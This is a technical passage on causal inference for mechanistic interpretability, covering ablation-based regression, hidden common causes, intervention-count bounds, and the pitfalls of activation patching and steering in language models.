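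Instead of relying on one order of removal, a researcher can ablate many random subsets and use regression to estimate each component's average effect. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) describes an early version of this method. It repeatedly ablates a random subset of a fixed size, records the output and then fits

score ≈ b + Σ θᵢmᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if component i is intact and 0 if the run ablates it. The coefficient θᵢ estimates how much the component adds to the score. For 144 heads, an ordinary regression needs at least 145 different subsets, because it has 144 coefficients and a constant to estimate.

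Ablating random subsets of heads can reveal the heads of an OR gate, which single ablations can't. Suppose each head is ablated with probability p. In the OR gate, ablating A₁ matters only if A₂ is also ablated, so the estimated effect is p. In the AND gate, ablating A₁ matters only if A₂ is intact, so the effect is 1 − p. At p = 0.5, both effects are 0.5, so the regression finds the heads of both gates but can't tell the gates apart. At p = 0.05, the effect in the OR gate is only 0.05.

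Larger groups of backups are much harder to detect. GPT-2 small has 11 name movers and backups in total. If any one of them were enough on its own, ablating one would matter only when the other ten were also ablated. Even at p = 0.5, all ten would be ablated in one run in 1,024.

Sparse recovery can reduce the number of runs when only a few components matter. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use it to find the attention heads that a model needs for a particular task. Their method relies on lasso regression, which favours solutions where most coefficients are zero. They assume that only k of the N heads matter and that the heads' effects roughly add up, so the method treats interactions as noise. In theory, the number of runs then needs to grow only in proportion to

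k · log(N/k)

For five important heads out of 1,024, this expression is about 27 with natural logarithms, but the theory leaves a constant multiplier unspecified. Bair and colleagues used between 100 and 400 runs. Each run ablates one subset of heads and measures the model's score on a set of test questions, such as 100 maths problems.

The table shows how many percentage points performance fell after ablating the top five heads that each method found in Llama 3.1 8B. The greedy search sweeps over all the heads five times. Each sweep finds the head whose ablation lowers performance most and adds it to the ablated set.

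| Task | Greedy search, 5,120 runs | Sweep, 1,024 runs | Random subsets | Runs with random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 100 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 200 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 200 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 100 |

The maths result for random subsets may be better than usual, since the average over three random seeds was 40.6 points with 100 runs and 52.4 with 300. The method was less reliable at identifying particular heads. On average, it found only a third of the sweep's top five heads with 100 runs and just over half with 300. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the effect on maths, so the choice of the other three matters less. The sweep is also an imperfect standard, because it ablates one head at a time, so it misses the heads of OR gates.

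This method saves more runs when fewer of the heads are important. The maths test used 100 runs, almost four times the theoretical figure of 27. For 26 important heads out of 144, as in Wang and colleagues' circuit, the expression gives about 45. If the same ratio applied, the method would need about 167 runs, more than the 144 in an ordinary sweep, so it would save nothing on GPT-2 small unless the researcher wanted only the few most important heads.

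A regression can also estimate interactions if it includes a term for each pair of heads. For the 144 heads, this raises the number of coefficients to 10,441, including the constant. If only 20 were nonzero, the same expression would give about 125 runs before any constant multiplier, far fewer than the 10,296 needed to ablate every pair. But this relies on interactions being rare, and self-repair involving many backups could produce many of them.

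ProxySPEX, an algorithm from Butler and colleagues (2026), estimates interactions between components by ablating random subsets of them. According to Bair and colleagues, it predicts the effects of ablations more accurately than methods that ignore interactions, but its original tests used 5,000 runs for each group of three layers. Bair and colleagues tested it with 500 runs on the 96 heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the five heads it selected lowered maths performance by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 for their own method, which used 300 runs on all 1,024 heads.

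This comparison doesn't show that interactions are unimportant. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original number of runs, and the three layers contained both heads that account for most of the effect on maths. Ablating those two alone lowers performance by 35 points, so a method could do well on this test without detecting any interactions.

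## Hidden common causes among a network's components

Two heads can vary together because something outside the researcher's graph influences both of them. The eight-experiment design for GPT-2 small assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that there are no such hidden common causes. Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, so a common cause is hidden only if they didn't choose it as a variable, whereas in medicine or genetics it may be impossible to measure. Similarly, Khanzadeh and colleagues got wrong certificates because their candidate models left out the part of the network that performed the computation.

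### What a graph of heads leaves out

A graph of heads most obviously omits the prompt, which influences every head. It also omits the MLP blocks and the normalisation step that all the heads in a layer share. If the graph includes heads only at the last token position, it omits their outputs at earlier positions, which several later heads may read.

An omitted MLP block can make two heads look connected. Suppose a block M is on for half of the prompts. Head A, in a later layer, matches M on 90 per cent of prompts, as does head B, which is in a layer after A's. Unrelated features of the prompt cause the mismatches, and A does not influence B.

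| Runs compared | B on when A is off | B on when A is on |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 18% | 82% |
| Prompts with M on | 90% | 90% |
| Prompts with M off | 10% | 10% |
| A set at random | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who records only the heads sees a gap of 64 percentage points and, knowing that A comes first, might conclude that A drives B. The binary design can lead to the same mistake. It guarantees an experiment that sets exactly one of the two heads, but that head may be B. Setting B doesn't change A, which rules out B→A, so the dependence between them in an experiment that sets neither seems to prove A→B. In GPT-2 small, the weights imply that nearly every such arrow exists, so the practical danger is mistaking a negligible connection for a strong one.

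Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, use two rules that simplify graphs with hidden variables:

1. If a hidden variable has causes, draw an arrow from each of its causes to each of its effects, then delete the arrows into it.
2. If one hidden variable influences only variables that another hidden variable also influences, delete the first.

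For an omitted MLP block, the first rule adds arrows from earlier heads to later ones and leaves the block as a common cause of the later heads. The second rule then deletes the block, because the prompt already influences all of those heads. The two rules remove normalisation and other token positions in the same way, so the prompt is the only hidden common cause left.

Including the prompt as a variable would make the graph causally sufficient, because each head's output is a function of the prompt and the earlier heads. But the prompt also determines every activation, so without intervention, activations do not vary between runs on the same prompt. By intervening, a researcher can run one prompt twice with different values of A, and any change in B must come from A. Ordinary activation patching makes this comparison, so hidden common causes are mainly a problem for passive statistics and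 designs that use them.

### What learned features leave out

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder is the part of the activations that its features miss. Later components receive this error as input along with the features. Guo and colleagues leave the error unchanged when they ablate or steer a feature, so it doesn't distort the measured effect. But it can still be a common cause of later features in data collected without interventions.

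Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call the assumption that nothing relevant is missing "feature completeness". They cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same model. The size of the autoencoder can therefore affect which common causes are hidden. Lin and Liu also found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of the 30 interpretability papers they checked, but this is weak evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details.

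Several features may also share one component. If a researcher records all 64 numbers that a head outputs at a position, none of those features is hidden. But Xu's clustering method reduced each head to its largest attention weight, so anything else the head computes could be a hidden common cause of two later heads.

Guo and colleagues give a formula for the error that such omissions cause. They compare an edit's first-order effect with the effect that a regression on passive data predicts, and split the difference into three terms. The omitted-variable term is

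(v − u) · γ

where u is the average change that the edit makes, v is the change that usually accompanies it in passive data, and γ is the average gradient. Suppose the edit raises one direction by 1, so u = (1, 0), but in passive data a second direction rises by 2 at the same time, so v = (1, 2). If γ = (0.1, 3), the term is 6. The regression predicts an effect of 6.1, while the true effect is 0.1. The other two terms are zero if the response is linear and the edit is the same on every prompt.

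One of their examples uses Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by a statistical importance score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9 to 40.3 per cent. The second edit was only a quarter the size of the first. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

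### The ordered pair condition

When two variables may share a hidden common cause, dependence observed without intervention can't establish that one causes the other, so the experimenter needs a stricter design. The ordered pair condition requires that, for any two variables i and j, one experiment sets i and leaves j alone, and another sets j and leaves i alone. A family of intervention targets that does this for all pairs is called a completely separating system. Hyttinen and colleagues report that, for linear models, this condition is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary to identify the causal structure among the recorded variables. The result doesn't assume causal sufficiency, acyclicity or faithfulness.

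As in the binary design, each variable gets a label of 0s and 1s, where the 1s mark the experiments that target it. For every pair of variables i and j, i needs a 1 somewhere that j has a 0, and j needs a 1 somewhere that i has a 0, so neither variable's set of experiments can contain the other's. Four experiments are enough for six variables, because the six four-digit labels with exactly two 1s meet this requirement.

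Sperner's theorem gives the largest possible number of labels. Write C(K, m) for the number of ways to choose m of K experiments, and put the K experiments in a random order. For a label with m 1s, the probability that its m experiments come first is 1/C(K, m). This is at least 1/C(K, ⌊K/2⌋), because the middle value of C is the largest. Two labels can't both have their experiments first in the same order, because one set would then contain the other. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and there can be no more than

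C(K, ⌊K/2⌋)

labels. Using every label with ⌊K/2⌋ 1s reaches this limit.

For 144 heads, ten experiments are required, compared with eight under causal sufficiency, because nine can handle only C(9, 4) = 126 variables, while ten can handle C(10, 5) = 252. At 500 prompts per experiment, that is 5,000 forward passes instead of 4,000. The increase in experiments is also small when each experiment can target at most eight heads. Each head must then be a target at least twice, unless it has an experiment to itself, so the 144 heads fill 288 target slots, which takes 36 experiments at eight slots each.

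| Most heads set at once | Experiments with causal sufficiency | Experiments for the ordered pair condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 144 |
| 8 | 32 | 36 |
| No limit | 8 | 10 |

Knowing the order of the layers reduces the number further, because the experimenter only has to set the earlier head of each pair and observe the later one. We can number the 12 layers backwards in binary, from 1011 for layer 0 to 0000 for layer 11, and run one experiment per digit, setting the layers that have a 1 there. At the first digit where two layers differ, the earlier layer has a 1 and the later one has a 0. For example, layers 5 and 7 are 0110 and 0100, so the experiment for the third digit sets layer 5 and leaves layer 7 alone. Four experiments are therefore enough for a linear model.

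### Why the count depends on linearity

In a linear model, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) uses a chain of three recorded variables, x→y→z, to show why linearity matters. A hidden variable u influences x and z, and another hidden variable v influences y and z. The question is whether x also causes z directly.

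Independence tests can't answer this if each experiment sets only one variable:

- Setting x changes z through y, whether or not the direct arrow exists. Comparing samples with the same y doesn't help, because y depends on both x and v. Among those samples, x is associated with v and therefore with z.
- Setting y leaves x and z dependent through u.
- Setting z cuts the arrow in question.

In a linear model, subtracting the indirect effect from the total effect gives the direct effect. Suppose raising x by 1 raises y by 2 and z by 7, while raising y by 1 raises z by 3. The route through y accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 of the 7, so the direct arrow from x to z has a strength of 1. The same calculation works across many layers. It starts with the connections between neighbouring layers, then subtracts the effects that pass through them from the total effects between layers further apart.

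Subtraction works only if the effect of y on z doesn't depend on the other variables. A transformer violates this condition in its attention, normalisation and MLP blocks, and backup heads are a clear example. The counts of ten and four therefore apply only to a linear approximation of the network. Hyttinen and colleagues mention a similar result for acyclic models of binary variables with "noisy-OR" mechanisms, where each active cause has its own chance of switching the effect on. Such a mechanism is close to an OR gate, but the result doesn't cover AND gates.

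Eberhardt also constructs two nonlinear models, one with the arrow x→z and one without, that produce identical data in passive observation and in every single-variable experiment. Setting both x and y distinguishes the models, but the difference is small. With x off and y on, z is on 77.75 per cent of the time if the arrow exists and 80 per cent if it doesn't.

### When independence tests are all there is

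Eberhardt generalises the example to N recorded variables, assuming acyclicity, faithfulness and the causal Markov condition (each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes) but not causal sufficiency. Under these assumptions, at least two causal structures imply the same independences in every experiment that sets at most N − 2 variables. In the worst case, identifying the structure takes N experiments, including one that sets N − 1 variables. For 144 heads, that means 144 experiments instead of eight, and the largest sets 143 heads.

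The proof assumes that every pair of variables has a hidden common cause, as happens when a graph of heads omits the prompt. If the order of the layers is known, the same argument requires the 11 experiments described earlier, one for each layer after the first. Each experiment sets all the layers before that one. Dropping the assumption of linearity therefore raises the number of experiments from four to 11, which is still trivial for a network of this size.

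The result requires faithfulness. In a third model, Eberhardt gives x a direct influence on z that no experiment on x, y and z can reveal. When u is off and y is on, switching x on raises the chance of z from 80 to 90 per cent if v is off, but lowers it from 80 to 70 per cent if v is on. These effects cancel, as do two smaller ones when u is on, so switching x on doesn't change the average chance of z. Anyone who could set u and v would find the influence. Setting them may be impossible in medicine, but in a network u and v are other activations or properties of the prompt, so a researcher who suspects a hidden common cause can add it to the graph.

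Ansanelli and colleagues show that, for variables with finitely many values, two structures can produce the same sets of data under every possible experiment on the recorded variables exactly when the two simplifying rules reduce them to the same graph. This holds even if the experimenter can set each variable to only one value, as in zero ablation. But the result assumes experiments on every subset of variables, and 144 heads have about 2.2 × 10⁴³ subsets. It also compares all the data that each structure could produce, so a particular model with one structure can still produce the same data as a model with the other, as Eberhardt's third model does.

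According to *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, single-variable experiments that set each variable once identify a less detailed graph, called a maximal ancestral graph. This graph joins two variables if they remain dependent no matter which other recorded variables we condition on. Eberhardt's two structures have the same maximal ancestral graph, which includes an edge from x to z. If the prompt is hidden, the graph joins every pair of heads, so it doesn't show which connections matter.

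### Designs that look for the hidden causes

Later designs try to locate the hidden common causes as well as the arrows. Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim (2017), in *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables*, do this in three stages:

1. Find which variables influence which, directly or indirectly. For each digit of the binary labels, one experiment sets the variables with a 1 and another sets those with a 0. A variable that was left alone depends on one that was set only if there is a causal route between them. This takes 2⌈log₂ N⌉ experiments, or 16 for 144 heads.
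2. Find the direct arrows in the same layer-by-layer way. This takes one experiment per step of the longest causal path, which is 11 for GPT-2 small.
3. Find the hidden common causes. For two variables with no arrow between them, set all their direct causes and test whether they are still dependent. For two variables with an arrow, use a "do-see" test.

The do-see test compares B's behaviour when A happens to be on with its behaviour when the experimenter switches A on. In the MLP example, B is on in 82 per cent of runs when A happens to be on and 50 per cent when the experimenter switches A on, and this difference reveals a common cause. In a larger graph, the experimenter must also set the other direct causes of both variables. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) notes that hidden causes take more samples to detect than which variables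 influence which, because detecting them requires accurate estimates of conditional effects.

Kocaoglu and colleagues designed the third stage for sparse graphs. Its do-see tests take up to 4d² experiments, where d is the largest number of arrows at any variable. Each head in GPT-2 small can have arrows to or from 132 others, so the tests could take up to 69,696 experiments. Testing all 9,504 arrows separately, with two experiments each, would take 19,008.

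Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove in *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) that the first stage requires a completely separating system, so the minimum for 144 heads is Sperner's count of ten experiments, six fewer than the 16 above. For the later stages, they replace d with a number τ that depends on the directions of the arrows. A variable counts toward a pair of variables if it is a direct or indirect cause of either one and two arrows point into it on a path between them. τ is the largest such count for any pair. Identifying the whole graph then takes on the order of Nτ log N + N log N experiments.

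This is an improvement when a few variables have many connections but the graph is otherwise sparse. A transformer's graph is dense throughout. Between a head in the first layer and one in the last, all 120 heads in the middle layers count towards τ. The random design that Addanki and colleagues use to find the direct arrows would need more than 40,000 experiments, whereas 11 are enough given the layer order. They also construct a graph for which any design with targets fixed in advance needs a number of experiments proportional to N.

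Both papers assume that each hidden variable influences exactly two recorded variables. The prompt influences all 144 heads, so their methods for locating hidden causes don't apply to a graph that omits the prompt. The first two stages of Kocaoglu and colleagues' method still work, because setting a variable cuts its links to hidden causes however many other variables those causes influence. Researchers have little reason to attempt the third stage in a network, since they already know what the graph omits.

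### When the variables have to be learned

All these designs assume the researcher knows what the variables are. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* distinguishes finding relations among recorded variables from reconstructing hidden ones, which requires additional assumptions about how the hidden variables affect the measurements. Researchers who look for features in a network's activations are trying to reconstruct hidden variables.

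Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that it can take surprisingly few experiments. They suppose that the recorded data X are a mixture of d hidden factors Z:

X = BZ

An environment is a dataset collected under one intervention on the hidden factors, and the researcher doesn't know which factors the intervention targets. On the order of log d environments are enough to recover the factors, the causal graph between them, the unknown matrix B and the targets, apart from the factors' order and scale. If each intervention targets only one factor, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to d.

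The method works because each intervention sets its targets to zero, which removes their directions from the data. Suppose three factors have directions b₁, b₂ and b₃, and each of three environments removes a different direction. The first environment's data vary only within the plane of b₂ and b₃, and the second's within the plane of b₁ and b₃. The two planes meet along b₃, which reveals the third factor's direction. Once all the directions are known, comparing passive data under two levels of noise gives the causal graph.

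The result relies on several assumptions:

- X is an exact linear mixture, with no measurement error.
- No factor's direction is a combination of the others, so there can't be more factors than recorded dimensions.
- The factors influence one another linearly and without cycles, and each has independent noise.
- The interventions form a completely separating system, and passive data are also available.
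- The passive data include two noise settings, and the ratio of noise variances between them is different for every factor.

If the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream were a mixture of 768 such factors, Sperner's formula would give 12 environments in addition to the passive data. The exact linear mixture is the most plausible assumption for a network because the residual stream is a sum, but sparse autoencoders typically use far more features than there are dimensions. For example, Guo and colleagues study feature number 102,779 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. These features also don't reconstruct the activation exactly.

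The theorem's other assumptions fit even less well. Features influence later features through nonlinear attention and MLP blocks, and a network has no independent noise for each feature. A researcher could add noise to the activations, but giving each unknown factor its own noise would require knowing its direction. The required interventions are difficult for the same reason. They must remove some factors completely and leave the mechanisms of the rest unchanged, but ablating a head removes everything the head writes, which may be parts of many factors.

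## When an ablation or patch is not a perfect intervention

Ablating a head overwrites everything it writes, so whether the ablation is a perfect intervention depends partly on what the researcher treats as a variable. It also depends on the replacement value and on what the rest of the network does with it. The counting results need an intervention to meet the first three conditions below, and interpretability researchers usually rely on the fourth as well:

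1. The new value does not depend on the target's causes.
2. If an experiment sets several targets, their values are independent of one another.
3. The edit directly changes its targets and nothing else.
4. Later components receive values in their normal range, so they respond as they would on real prompts.

The formal definition of a perfect intervention doesn't include the fourth condition. Ablation doesn't change the network's weights, so every later component still computes the same function. But an unusual input can make a component behave in ways it never does on ordinary prompts, and an experiment that triggers this behavior provides little evidence about how the network normally works.

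### Choosing the replacement value

In their simplest form, zero, mean and resampled ablation all meet the first condition. So does optimised ablation, which uses the constant that damages the behaviour least. To see how much the choice of replacement can matter, suppose a head outputs 4 on three-quarters of prompts and 8 on the rest, and the damage is the distance between its normal output and the replacement.

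| Ablation | Replacement | Does the head ever output this? | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | no | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | no | 1.5 |
| Resampled | 4 or 8 | yes | 1.5 |
| Optimised | 4 | yes | 1 |

A circuit search that discards components with an effect below 1.2 would keep this head under mean or resampled ablation but drop it under optimised ablation. Zero ablation makes the head look five times as important as optimised ablation does, and most of that damage comes from using zero as the replacement value, not from losing information about the prompt. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe the evidence for a circuit as an effect "for the chosen ablation".

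Optimised ablation isn't neutral either, because the researcher picks the constant by looking at the behaviour. The constant may hold a later component at a setting that suits the task, which would hide some of the damage. A real head also outputs 64 numbers, and only resampling guarantees a combination that the head sometimes produces. The average and the optimised constant may not match any of the head's outputs.

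Researchers often let the replacement depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged separately for each sentence template, so their mean-ablated heads still reflected the template, as did the heads they left alone. Patching between clean and corrupted prompts that differ in one name preserves even more, because the patched value carries over everything else about the sentence. This helps measure that name's effect, but it breaks the first condition. A patched head will correlate with any other head that responds to the sentence's length or grammar, whether or not one influences the other. Drawing the donor prompt at random avoids this correlation.

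### Many heads from one donor prompt

The second condition fails if a researcher patches several heads from the same donor, even a random one. Suppose heads A and B are each on for half of the prompts and have the same value on 90 per cent of them, and a later head C copies B and does not depend on A. If both patched values come from one donor, C matches A in 90 per cent of runs, so A appears to influence C. If they come from separate random donors, C matches A in only half of the runs, the rate expected by chance.

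Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, mention correlated "fat-hand" interventions like these and warn that their counts of required interventions do not hold in general for such interventions. In principle, comparing runs with the same value of B could correct for the correlation. But a head's full output may identify the donor prompt and so determine the values of all the other patched heads, which is the same problem as with passive data.

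Using a separate donor prompt for each patched head adds little computation. A researcher can run 500 prompts once, store every head's activations, and then draw each patched value from a different prompt. For the eight-experiment design on 144 heads, this raises the total from 4,000 forward passes to 4,500.

Separate donors, however, make the fourth condition harder to meet. A and B disagree on 10 per cent of ordinary prompts but in half of the runs with separate donors. With 54 or 55 patched heads, almost every run contains a combination that no prompt would produce. Values that normally depend on one another can't be made independent without creating unusual combinations, so a joint experiment has to partly violate one condition to satisfy the other. Mean ablation avoids the correlation because its values are constant, but for the same reason it can't show which head caused a change.

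### Features that overlap

Overwriting one head's output directly changes only that head, because the researcher controls exactly which numbers the code replaces. The third condition is harder to meet if the variables are learned features, which are directions in a shared space that usually has fewer dimensions than features. If two features have unit-length directions with an inner product of 0.3, raising one by 10 also raises the reading of the other by 3.

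Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a bound on the resulting error. They compare the output after an ideal edit to one feature with the output of a model that reads its features from overlapping directions. The part of the bound due to the edit grows in proportion to

δ² · (d − 1) · μ

where δ is the size of the edit, d is the number of features and μ is the average squared inner product between two different features. Doubling an edit therefore quadruples this part of the bound.

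The overlap can't be zero when d is larger than the number of dimensions m. By the Welch bound, (d − 1) · μ is at least d/m − 1. Miller and colleagues used 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, so this lower bound is about 27. A typical pair of features could have an inner product of only 0.02, but each feature can interfere with 65,535 others. The interference matters less in practice if the model discards readings close to zero, as their autoencoder does by keeping only the 20 strongest features.

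To reduce the overlap, they trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap, inserted it halfway through the model and then adapted the model around it. They tested the result on maths problems by swapping the feature for one first name with the feature for another, in 3,960 combinations of problem and names. The new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2 per cent without one, and the model solved about as many problems.

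This is some evidence that overlap makes clean edits harder, but the maths score is a weak test for side effects because a person's name is irrelevant to the arithmetic. Two weaker penalties also did worse than no penalty on both of the paper's other measures of side effects. The retrained model is a different network, so its tidier features don't show how to make a clean edit in the original.

### The subspace illusion

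Researchers sometimes patch a single direction within a component because they expect a feature to occupy a direction rather than the whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can appear to locate a feature in a place the model doesn't use.

Suppose a component's activation is (h₁, h₂). The value of h₁ is 1 or −1 depending on which name comes first in the sentence, but no later component reads it. The value of h₂ is 0 on every prompt, but later components would respond if it changed. The current prompt gives (−1, 0) and the donor gives (1, 0). Patching h₁, h₂ or both has no effect on the output. Now patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1):

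- The current activation splits into (−0.5, −0.5) along the diagonal and (−0.5, 0.5) at right angles to it.
- The donor's part along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5).
- Swapping in the donor's part gives (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1).

The patch has turned on h₂, and this alone changes the output as if the diagonal direction carried the name order, even though the difference between the prompts comes entirely from h₁.

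Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. They applied it to the MLP block in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the average logit difference favours the wrong name.

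| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| only the part of that direction that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP block had a large effect, although patching the whole block did not change the answer. Most of the effect also disappeared once Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, and they accept it as a genuine representation of name order.

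In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. Their main argument uses a small network from the original paper, with an input x, hidden values (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃. Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal here. If x is 1 and the donor's input is 5, patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the part of that direction that lies along the output weights changes it to 1.8. The genuine direction keeps only 20 per cent of its effect, so it fails the check meant to expose illusions.

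They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect is still significant because several components share the signal, so three components with effects of this size would together reliably change the answer.

The reply shows that a large drop on the last check isn't enough to call a direction illusory. It does less to explain why one direction in the MLP block had more effect than the whole block. The block may contain two real signals that normally cancel, so that patching one upsets the balance. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because their results suggest that almost every MLP block between two communicating components would need such a pair. They also concede that in the small network, rotating the hidden values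 swaps the genuine and illusory directions, so the distinction there is artificial.

Recovering a causal graph doesn't require settling this dispute. The patch correctly shows that the weights connect h₂ to the output. But it would be wrong to conclude that the connection carries name order on ordinary prompts, since no prompt produces (0, 1).

### Activations that no prompt produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat the subspace illusion as one case of a wider problem, which is that interventions can produce activations unlike the model's natural ones. If a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that something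 similar can happen for any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. In real models, they tested learned subspaces, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and edits that add the average difference between two classes. All three produced activations measurably different from natural ones.

The unusual part of an activation is harmless if later weights ignore it. In other cases, it activates a route that the network never otherwise uses. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units that answers "A" whenever any unit is active. On natural class-A inputs, either unit 1 or unit 2 is active and unit 3 is inactive. They then take two class-B inputs and add the average difference between the classes. The answer changes to "A" for both, but for one of them only unit 3 is active. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes.

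The same edit can also have delayed effects. In an extended version of the network, the edited run switches to a third answer once a separate context value passes 0.75, whereas unedited runs switch only once it passes 1.25.

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation to the nearest point between natural class-A activations. In their example this silences unit 3, which they take to confirm that the effect was artificial. But the nearest point is the average of the two class-A activations, and the network doesn't classify that average as "A" either. The same correction would undo the other edit, which worked through unit 1, as some natural inputs do. Averages of natural activations can therefore be unnatural, which is a problem for both mean ablation and this safeguard.

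They had more success with a training objective that favors edited activations that are close to natural ones. Adding it to DAS training with a small weight brought the edited activations of a 7-billion-parameter language model closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic test, replacing the usual DAS objective with a modified version of this one reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches worked at least as well. They caution that smaller deviations make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out.

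*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt can produce. Because only countably many points in the continuous activation space come from prompts, a shifted activation will almost never land on one. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one token position fails at the next. However, the theorem only rules out exact equality. It applies equally to a change in the tenth decimal place, so it can't show that a steered activation is far from normal or that the model responds to it abnormally.

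*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that, in a Qwen model, a steering vector for the intended task had 54 per cent of the effect of copying in the target activations at all later layers. A vector for a different task had 67 per cent, so the effect wasn't specific to the intended task. In a Llama model, the effect did depend on the vector's direction, but further tests found no evidence that the vector recreated the natural activation. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that steering along the curve where a model's natural activations lie kept its predictions much closer to the target than steering in a straight line.

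*reward-lens* (2026) describes a tool that automatically checks for unusual activations. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's normal activations and flags patched ones whose Mahalanobis distance (distance relative to the normal spread) is above 2. Taken literally, this threshold is far too strict for an attention head, because an ordinary activation made up of 64 Gaussian-distributed numbers has a distance of about 8. The tool then labels a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10 per cent of the original difference in score, but patches of components that matter would also meet this criterion.

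### Soft interventions and the single experiment

Many edits to networks are soft interventions, which change a component without cutting it off from its causes. Adding a steering vector to a head's output shifts that output but leaves it dependent on the prompt and on earlier heads. The partial masks in mask learning also leave some of the dependence in place. Eberhardt and Scheines compare soft interventions to giving people an extra $10,000 a year instead of assigning their incomes at random, so that income still depends on education and background.

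One might expect soft interventions to be less informative, but Eberhardt and Scheines show that they can need fewer experiments:

| Type of intervention | One target per experiment | Any number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | N − 1 | ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 |
| Soft | N − 1 | 1 |

The single experiment nudges all but one of the variables, each by its own random amount. The experimenter controls and records the nudge to A, which is a cause of A. If B also causes A, then nudge→A←B is a v-structure, so the nudge and B are independent but become dependent conditional on A. If A causes B instead, the nudge and B are dependent even without conditioning on A. Perfect interventions on both A and B in the same experiment can't reveal the direction of an arrow between them, because setting both variables removes it.

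For 144 heads, one experiment with soft interventions would replace eight. But it would need more independence tests with larger conditioning sets, which require more data, and it would rely more heavily on causal sufficiency, the assumption that the variables have no hidden common causes. Soft interventions leave the influence of such causes intact, and in a graph of heads the prompt is one of them. Eberhardt and Scheines give two graphs of three variables, identical except that one has an extra arrow, which no soft intervention on those variables can distinguish if every pair has a hidden common cause.

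A researcher can get around this by running one prompt repeatedly with new random nudges, so that the nudges are the only source of variation. But if the nudges are small, the experiment only estimates the gradient of each head's output with respect to each earlier head's output, and backward passes compute that gradient exactly. Large nudges could reveal more, such as backup heads taking over, but they are more likely to push activations outside their normal range.

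### Which graphs soft interventions can distinguish

*Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) extends the theory of interventional equivalence to interventions that change how a target depends on its parents, whether or not they cut the dependence. The paper adds a vertex to the graph for each experiment, with arrows to that experiment's targets. When passive data are available, two graphs are equivalent exactly when their extended graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures.

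Take a soft intervention on variable 2 in the three-variable chain, and write ζ for the added vertex:

| Graph | V-structure with ζ |
|---|---|
| 1→2→3 | ζ→2←1 |
| 1←2←3 | ζ→2←3 |
| 1←2→3 | none |

All three are different, so the experiment identifies the graph, just as randomising variable 2 would. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, if passive data are available, soft and perfect interventions on the same targets leave the same graphs indistinguishable. The eight-experiment design therefore keeps its guarantee even if its interventions are soft, provided that there are no hidden common causes and every combination of values can occur. A network without added noise doesn't meet the last requirement.

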